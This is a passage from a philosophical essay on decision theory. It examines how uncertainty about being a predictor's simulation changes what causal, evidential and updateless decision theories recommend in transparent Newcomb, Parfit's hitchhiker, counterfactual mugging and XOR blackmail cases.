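If you know that the predictor simulates only the sight of an empty box, you must be real if you see a full box, and you should take both boxes. If you see an empty box, you might be the simulation. You should then take only the empty box and leave the $1,000, because if you are the simulation, that puts a million dollars in front of the real chooser. CDT with thirding recommends both responses, and following them earns you $1,001,000, the most that any policy can earn. So simulation uncertainty gives you a reason to one-box only when you see what a simulated chooser might see.

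The essay also considers a predictor who runs both simulations, one with a full box and one with an empty box. It puts your credence in being simulated at 2/3 under both thirding and halfing. That is right before you look, but once you see a full box, you know you aren't the simulation with the empty box. If you always one-box, your credence then falls to 1/2. With the usual prizes, this doesn't change what you should do.

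### Parfit's hitchhiker

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. You are dying in a desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 there. Once you arrive, paying gains you nothing, so you would keep the money if you followed either CDT or EDT. The driver foresees this and leaves you in the desert.

Reaching the city corresponds to seeing the million, and the fare to the $1,000 you leave behind. If the driver made his prediction by simulating your arrival, then when you reach the city you may be the simulation, and paying may get the real traveller out of the desert. Under CDT with thirding, paying for certain is the only ratifiable policy if you value the rescue at more than twice the fare.

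### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker, people who give up money usually end up better off. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing back. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid after tails. He explains this, tells you that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100.

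Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. But after tails, paying only loses you $100, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. Nesov's setup rules out the usual other reasons to pay. You couldn't have committed to paying, because you didn't know about the game until the coin had landed. You will never meet the predictor again. The coin is also deterministic, so there is no version of you in another quantum branch who collects the $10,000.

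If the predictor forecasts by simulation, then after heads he simulates you hearing that the coin landed tails and that he wants $100, to learn what you would have said after tails. Hearing the request therefore no longer proves that the real coin landed tails, because one simulated chooser hears it after heads and one real chooser hears it after tails. Thirding and halfing both give you a credence of one half in being the simulated one.

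Paying earns the real chooser $10,000 if you are the simulation and costs you $100 if you are real. The CDT advantage of paying is ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100, or $4,950. This equals the value of paying as calculated before the coin toss, because exactly one chooser hears the request whichever way the coin lands. The EDT advantage is the same, since no world contains a second chooser whose payment would also count.

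The agreement is more fragile if the predictor runs his simulation before he tosses the coin. There is then a simulated chooser whether the coin lands heads or tails, and also a real one if it lands tails.

| Your situation | Thirding | Halfing | Gain from paying, CDT | Gain from paying, EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, simulated chooser | 1/3 | 1/2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tails, simulated chooser | 1/3 | 1/4 | $0 | −$100 |
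| Tails, real chooser | 1/3 | 1/4 | −$100 | −$100 |

All four combinations still recommend paying, but they disagree about how large the prize has to be.

| How you decide | Expected gain from paying | Pay $100 if the prize is above |
|---|---|---|
| Best advance plan | $4,950 | $100 |
| CDT with thirding | $3,300 | $100 |
| CDT with halfing | $4,975 | $50 |
| EDT with halfing | $4,950 | $100 |
| EDT with thirding | $3,267 | $200 |

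CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing again match the best plan. CDT with thirding puts the gain from paying at $3,300 rather than $4,950 because an average of 1.5 choosers hear the request, and 1.5 × 3,300 is 4,950. When the predictor tossed a coin to decide whether to simulate, CDT with halfing recommended one-boxing in too few cases. Here it recommends paying in too many, because the extra chooser is in the world where paying loses money. EDT with thirding now sets the minimum prize for paying too high. If the predictor ran two simulations after heads and none after tails, EDT with thirding would make the opposite mistake and recommend paying $101 after tails to get $100 after heads.

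Nesov also stipulates that the predictor is completely honest, which is a problem for the simulation argument. If the coin landed heads and the predictor tells a simulated chooser that it landed tails, his statement is false unless he means a simulated coin. If you are sure that he would never mislead even a simulation about the real coin, the request does prove that the coin landed tails, and he must make his forecast some other way.

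### Updateless reasoning

You can also justify paying by granting that the coin landed tails but denying that this should affect your decision. An updateless reasoner follows the policy that was best according to her prior beliefs, whatever she has observed since. The computer engineer Wei Dai first set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), as a design for an AI.

Dai's algorithm takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. For each possible output, it computes what would follow in every world its preferences cover, including worlds where another program's behaviour depends on what the algorithm would return for that input. It weights these worlds by their prior probabilities and doesn't rule any out because of what it has observed. In counterfactual mugging, the tails world contains the algorithm itself, and the heads world contains a predictor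 whose forecast depends on the algorithm's output. Each world has a weight of one half, so the algorithm pays.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for a later version:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, E is a complete course of events, M(f, E) is how probable the algorithm considers E if it follows f, and U(E) is the value of E. The algorithm finds the rule with the highest total before it looks at any input, then does what that rule prescribes for the input it gets. It therefore follows the plan that would have been best to adopt in advance, even if it never had an opportunity to plan.

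An updateless reasoner still learns from experience. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The reasoner has to state the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher for more accurate forecasts. The best rule is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, which is what ordinary updating recommends. The two approaches differ only when your response to an observation affects what happens in worlds where you don't make that observation.

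Treutlein (2017) claims in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that being uncertain whether you are the simulation makes the reasoning of ordinary decision theories "more updateless", because you reason from a more impartial position, before you know exactly where you are in the problem.

His claim is easiest to see by comparing the worlds each kind of reasoner ignores. Ordinary updating discards every world in which nobody is in your situation. In the original mugging, that includes the heads world, even though your willingness to pay decides whether you get $10,000 there. But if the predictor learns how you respond to the request by making it to a copy of you, somebody in the heads world is in your situation, so you keep that world. You then discard only worlds in which nobody hears the request and your response to it makes no difference, and Dai's algorithm can ignore those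 too.

The two kinds of reasoner still think of themselves differently. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 post, sums up Dai's view as "You're all your copies at once." An updateless reasoner therefore doesn't need to assign a credence to being the simulation or choose between thirding and halfing. A causal theorist has to do both, and she reaches the same answer as the updateless reasoner only if she chooses thirding.

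### Where the two part

The original mugging doesn't specify how the predictor makes his forecast. Let s be your prior credence that he does it by simulating the request after heads, and suppose that otherwise he uses some equally accurate method that involves no copy of you. When you hear the request, your credence in being the simulation is s/(1 + s), and the gain from paying under CDT is

(10,000s − 100)/(1 + s)

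which is positive only when s is above 1%. EDT has the same cutoff. An updateless reasoner pays at any value of s, since the policy of paying is worth $4,950 whatever the predictor's method. Parfit's driver might read your face like a poker player, in which case you can be sure on reaching the city that you are real. An updateless reasoner still pays him, while CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money.

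A commenter on Nesov's post invented another predictor, No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives you $10,000 if you are the sort of person who would refuse the mugger. Let n be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of the mugger. Paying is then worth 4,950 × (1 − n) as a policy and refusing is worth 10,000n, so an updateless reasoner pays only if n is below about 0.33. Other commenters objected that once you have met the mugger, the chance of No-mega hardly matters. That makes sense if you update, but an updateless reasoner must keep using her prior.

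If No-mega forecasts by simulating the mugger's request, a causal theorist who uses thirding has the same cutoff of 0.33, because she may be in No-mega's simulation when she hears the request. If he forecasts some other way, she can infer from the request that she hasn't met him, so she ignores him and pays a mugger who simulates, however likely No-mega was beforehand.

CDT and updateless reasoning also recommend different choices when a chooser is convinced that she is real, perhaps because she is certain that simulations have no experiences. If she follows CDT, she then refuses to pay the mugger, while an updateless reasoner with the same view of consciousness pays.

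If only the real chooser receives a certificate of being real, the forecast depends on what you do without one, so the best advance plan is to pay if you have no certificate and refuse if you have one. CDT and updateless reasoning both recommend this plan, which is worth $5,000. They disagree about whether to pay after receiving the certificate only if the predictor can also foresee, without a simulation, what you would do in that case.

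Concern for the real chooser matters here too. In the basic case, CDT recommends paying only if a simulated chooser values a dollar for the real one more than a cent for itself. A completely selfish causal theorist therefore refuses, but a selfish updateless reasoner pays, because before the coin toss there was only one person, and paying was the best policy for her. To follow that policy, she has to keep acting on her earlier preferences as well as her earlier beliefs, and care about money she would have received in a world she knows isn't actual.

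A causal theorist can still settle on a worse choice, as she could with Neal's three simulations, even if she cares about the real chooser and the predictor is certain to simulate her. Suppose the predictor pays out after heads only if at least two of three simulations pay. Refusing is then ratifiable, though the best advance plan is to pay almost every time.

### Whether the agreement supports updateless reasoning

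An updateless reasoner can point out that her advice doesn't depend on how the predictor works. If two predictors have the same record but only one simulates people, each policy has the same expected winnings against both. A causal theorist will pay the predictor who simulates and refuse the other. If she can't tell which she has met, her choice depends on whether her credence in simulation is 0.9% or 1.1%. If it is rational to pay the predictor who simulates, refusing the other may seem arbitrary.

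She can also cite a symmetrical version of the mugging. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks you for $100 and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. But this version doesn't require updateless reasoning, because EDT also tells you to pay as long as your response to one result is good evidence of your response to the other.

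The main reason to doubt that the agreement supports her is that a simulation changes what you know. Nesov asked whether you should give up $100 for "only counterfactual benefit". Someone who may be the simulation might produce an actual benefit by paying, because if she is the simulation, a real person receives $10,000 when she pays. Even after she has updated on all her evidence, the coin may have landed heads. Her decision therefore can't show what someone whose evidence rules out heads should do.

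Updateless reasoners' winnings do not settle the matter, just as one-boxers' winnings did not settle the original dispute. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz grants that one-boxers usually end up richer with transparent boxes too, but he still thinks two-boxing is the rational choice. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how much it benefits the person who has it.

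People may also want to pay the mugger for reasons that have nothing to do with simulations or updating. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* bases the same recommendations on "cooperating with your past self". This fits Parfit's hitchhiker well, since the traveller in the desert would gladly have bound himself to pay. It fits the mugging less well, because your past self had never heard of the game and made no promise.

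Another commenter on Nesov's post suggested a more familiar case. A lottery has two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are out when the sellers call, so your friend Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Several readers agreed that they would owe him the money. But others pointed out that you and Bob are old friends, that you want him to do you similar favours in future, and that his decision to buy the ticket didn't depend on whether you were the sort of person who would repay him. Nesov's predictor offers you no friendship or future favours, so the intuition about Bob is poor evidence that you should pay the predictor.

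The argument from the two predictors is therefore the updateless reasoner's best argument. It depends on the assumption that if every policy has the same expected winnings against both predictors, the same choice must be rational against both. A causal theorist rejects that assumption because she thinks it matters whether paying can still cause anyone to receive the $10,000. Someone who accepts it and judges policies by their prior expected winnings already has a reason to pay the predictor who doesn't simulate, so she doesn't need the comparison with the one who does.

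## A blackmail letter that tests evidential decision theory

With transparent boxes, CDT and EDT both recommended something worse than the best advance plan, and a simulation could correct both. In the blackmail problem, CDT already agrees with the best advance plan, while EDT recommends paying the blackmailer for nothing. If the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them, EDT may recommend refusing instead, depending on the rule for self-locating belief and how often he runs the simulation.

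### The message and the letter

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. A scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends the system a message if either there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't pay. The message asks for $100 million and includes this rule, but not which of the two conditions holds.

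Levinstein and Soares tell the story about a house in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Their version is known as XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would mean $1,000,000 of damage. Suppose the probability is 1%. An honest predictor finds out the truth and sends you a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these holds:

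- your house has no termites, and you will pay
- your house has termites, and you will not pay

You receive the letter, which explains the rule. If you pay, you have no termites and lose only $1,000, but if you refuse, you have termites and lose $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because the termites are either there or not, and the predictor isn't offering to remove them.

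| Your policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if you get the letter | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if you get the letter | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

A policy of paying costs $990 more on average than a policy of refusing, and it prevents no damage, because your policy affects only whether you get a letter. In the stock-market version, that policy costs $99.6 million on average.

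Ellery Eells defended EDT against similar objections by arguing that people who know their own motives well enough, such as the man choosing between scholarship and baseball, learn nothing more from their acts. Soares and Fallenstein say this defence fails here. However well you know your motives, a perfect predictor's letter still links the termites to your final choice.

### A simulated reader

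Suppose the predictor forecasts your response by simulating you reading the letter, and runs this simulation whether or not your house has termites. Then when you read the letter, you might be the simulated chooser. Assume that the real and simulated choosers always decide alike and that both care about the real chooser's losses.

| What you do | Readers if there are termites | Readers if there are no termites |
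|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 (simulated) | 2 (simulated and real) |
| Refuse | 2 (simulated and real) | 1 (simulated) |

Under halfing, the letter gives you no evidence about the termites, because somebody reads it in every possible world. Their probability stays at 1% whatever you do. Your expected loss is then $10,990 if you pay and $10,000 if you refuse, so EDT recommends refusing.

Under thirding, the probability of termites depends on your choice:

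- if you pay: (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2), or about 0.5%
- if you refuse: (0.01 × 2) / (0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1), or about 2%

The expected loss is now $6,020 if you pay and $19,802 if you refuse. EDT still recommends paying, because of the same double counting that made its recommendation differ from the best advance plan when the predictor tossed a coin.

CDT recommends refusing under both rules. If you are real, paying loses you $1,000. If you are simulated, paying brings the real chooser a letter if she has no termites and spares her one if she has them, and a letter costs her money only if she pays. Let p be the probability that you pay. With thirding, the CDT advantage of paying is

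−(10 + 1,960p) / (1.01 + 0.98p)

dollars, which is negative at every p. Refusing with certainty is therefore the only ratifiable policy.

Treutlein applied simulation uncertainty to evidential blackmail in 2017. He points out that a simulation would not serve its purpose if you could tell whether you were in it, and says this uncertainty changes many of the answers decision theories give in problems with predictors. In the termite case, it can change EDT's answer but not CDT's.

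As in counterfactual mugging, the predictor has to be willing to mislead a simulated chooser, who reads the letter even when neither condition for sending it holds. If you are sure he wouldn't mislead a simulation, the letter must be true, and EDT recommends paying under both rules.

### The size of the demand

EDT with thirding doesn't recommend paying every demand. With the termite figures, it recommends paying anything up to about $14,850.

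The demand in the stock-market version is far above the corresponding limit. If the researcher always simulates the system reading the message, the probability of a scandal under thirding is about 0.2% if the system pays and 0.8% if it refuses. That difference is worth about $0.9 million, but paying costs almost $100 million. EDT therefore recommends refusing under both rules. Without the simulation, EDT recommended paying because the loss was certain to be $100 million if the system paid and $150 million if it refused.

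### More simulations, or only occasional ones

Suppose the predictor runs several simulations of you reading the termite letter, whether or not there are termites. Halfing still leaves the probability of termites at 1%, so EDT with halfing recommends refusing. Thirding gives these figures:

| Number of simulations | Chance of termites if you pay | Chance of termites if you refuse | EDT advantage of paying |
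|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503% | 1.980% | $13,782 |
| 10 | 0.910% | 1.099% | $899 |
| 19 | 0.950% | 1.052% | $26 |
| 20 | 0.953% | 1.049% | −$24 |
| 100 | 0.990% | 1.010% | −$793 |

With 20 or more simulations, EDT recommends refusing even under thirding. The real chooser is one reader among many, so whether she gets a letter hardly affects your credences. Extra simulations bring EDT with thirding closer to the best advance plan here, where the predictor runs the same number whether or not there are termites. They moved it further from the best plan when he ran them only after Tails.

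The predictor might instead simulate you only some of the time, and otherwise use an equally accurate method that involves no copy of you. Let s be the probability that he runs one simulation, and suppose this doesn't depend on the termites. A halfer must now discard the worlds in which nobody reads the letter, so the probability of termites is

- if you pay: 0.01s / (0.01s + 0.99)
- if you refuse: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99s)

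| s | Chance of termites if you pay | Chance of termites if you refuse | EDT advantage of paying, halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | $999,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.503% | 1.980% | $13,782 |
| 0.9 | 0.901% | 1.110% | $1,099 |
| 0.99 | 0.990% | 1.010% | −$791 |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | −$990 |

EDT with halfing recommends refusing only when s is above about 0.951. The calculation is the same if s is your prior credence that the predictor works by simulation, so under EDT a halfer who is 90% confident of this should still pay. EDT with thirding recommends paying at every value of s.

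The predictor could also inspect the house before deciding whether to simulate you. Suppose he simulates you only if he finds termites. Then nobody reads the letter if the house is sound and you would refuse, so refusing proves that you have termites. If he simulates you only when he finds none, paying proves that you have none, while refusing leaves the probability of termites at 1%. EDT recommends paying in both cases, whether you use halfing or thirding.

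### Other ways to lose the halfer's answer

Suppose the predictor always simulates you, and tosses a coin to decide whether the simulated letter is red and any real letter blue, or the reverse. You read a red letter. Suppose also that you would pay whatever the colour. If there are no termites, both the simulated and the real chooser get letters, so one of them is sure to read a red one. If there are termites, only the simulated chooser gets a letter, and it is red half the time. If you are a halfer, your probability of termites is therefore about 0.5% if you pay and, by the same reasoning, about 2% if you refuse. These are the thirder's credences, so you should pay under EDT, as with the coloured wallpaper. Conitzer's Dutch book relies on the same kind of link between choosers.

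Halfing also counts only the choosers who share your situation. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a version of the self-sampling assumption that counts every observer-moment, meaning every moment of anyone's experience. This version gives more credence to worlds in which a larger share of observer-moments resemble yours. In a populated world, one extra reader barely changes the total number of moments, so the share spent reading your letter nearly doubles. The credences are then almost the same as under thirding, and EDT again recommends paying.

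Even with ordinary halfing and a predictor who always simulates you, EDT recommends refusing only if you care strongly about the real chooser. If you care only about your own losses, paying means a 49.5% chance that you are real and lose $1,000, for an expected loss of $495. Refusing means a 0.5% chance that you are real and lose $1,000,000, for an expected loss of $5,000, so EDT recommends paying. It recommends refusing only if you value a dollar for the real chooser at more than about 82 cents for yourself, whereas a tenth of a cent was enough in the original simulation argument.

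### A coin and two lights

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a case that depends on the same rules but doesn't need a predictor. The title comes from Lewis, who complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" because it recommends acts that bring good news without improving anything.

John's kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed Heads and torture him if it landed Tails. He first goes through two rounds, and in each one a light flashes red or green, with a 90% chance of matching the coin (red for Tails, green for Heads). Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John sees a red light and is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees one. Should he pay?

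Isaacs and Levinstein think he obviously shouldn't pay, because paying only makes the light less informative. But they argue that EDT recommends paying if he cares much more about torture than about a dollar. Under thirding, his credence that he will be tortured is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does, because paying would make some of the red lights he might be seeing meaningless.

They acknowledge that a halfer can reject this argument. Paying affects only how many red lights John sees, not whether he sees at least one, so his credence under halfing is about 84% either way and EDT recommends keeping the dollar. To show a drawback of this reply, they mention a variant in which the kidnappers replace each green flash with green, green, red and each red flash with green, red, red. John is now certain to see both colours however the coin landed, so under halfing neither colour is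 evidence about the coin, though many people would think that a red flash still suggests Tails.

They see XOR blackmail as further evidence against EDT, but they prefer John's case because he needs to predict only himself and directly tampers with a signal.

### Threats that paying can stop

CDT does badly in Soares and Fallenstein's other blackmail case. A researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the AI system at least $150 million. Once the researcher deploys it, the system can stop it only by paying $100 million within a day. The researcher will deploy it only when confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is deployed, CDT recommends paying, because paying prevents a larger loss. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus.

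If the researcher predicts by simulating the system's response to the threat, a system that faces the threat may be the simulation, and by refusing it can prevent the real attack. Taking the damage as $150 million, the CDT advantage of paying with thirding is

(100p − 150) / (1 + p)

million dollars, where p is the probability that the system pays. This is negative at every p, so the simulation leads CDT to recommend refusing.

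*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) discusses a similar threat, mechanical blackmail, in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. The advantage of paying is now (1,998,000p − 1,000,000) / (1 + p) dollars, which is positive when p is above about 0.5005. So certain refusal and certain payment are both ratifiable. A causal theorist who expects to pay has a reason to pay, even though a policy of refusing would have kept her from being a target.

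Functional decision theory recommends refusing even if the predictor doesn't use a simulation, and this recommendation doesn't require a perfect predictor. If someone who always refuses faces the threat 0.09% of the time, she loses $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for someone who always faces it and pays.

### The case for paying

An evidential theorist can defend paying in response to the termite letter by comparing people who have received one. Suppose the predictor uses no simulations. Out of 10,000 people who would pay, about 9,900 get a letter, and each loses $1,000. Out of 10,000 who would refuse, about 100 get a letter, and each loses $1,000,000. Averaged over all 10,000 people in each group, the refusers still lose $990 less, but only because 9,900 of them get no letter and lose nothing, and someone holding a real letter knows she isn't one of those 9,900.

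*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives a general reason to leave those people out. It argues that once you know how a coin landed, the world in which it landed the other way "simply doesn't exist", whatever weight it deserved beforehand. As with Beauty's bets, an evidential theorist would commit to refusing if she could do so in advance, but would otherwise pay. An updateless reasoner would refuse even without committing in advance.

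This reply weakens the familiar argument that one-boxers are rational because they end up richer. People who pay the blackmailer end up poorer as a group, so an evidential theorist has to compare only people with the same evidence. She can do this consistently, since everyone in the standard Newcomb's problem has the same evidence when they choose, and one-boxers still do better. But her opponents dispute this restriction, among other things. Isaacs and Levinstein think John's case also undermines the argument from wealth.

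If the predictor uses a simulation, the defence of paying depends on thirding. The essay finds no principled objection to considering both how likely each world is and how many agents in it will act as you do. An evidential theorist who accepts this can say that her credence in termites already allows for the possibility that she is simulated, and is still about 1.5 percentage points lower if she pays.

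A comment on *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem*, a link post for Treutlein's article, defends EDT differently. The commenter compares blackmail to a violent attack and argues that losing money to blackmail doesn't show that EDT is a bad theory, because attackers could equally single out people who follow CDT. The commenter adds that ransomware victims often pay and think they are better off for it.

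The ransomware comparison fits mechanical blackmail better, since paying can get the victim's files back but does nothing about termites. The predictor also doesn't single out evidential theorists, because he treats everyone who would pay alike, whatever their reasons. Causal theorists already accept the commenter's broader point in Newcomb's problem, where they say that a predictor can enrich people for choosing irrationally. So they can't treat the $990 as proof that paying is irrational, and must instead argue that it is irrational because it does nothing about the termites.
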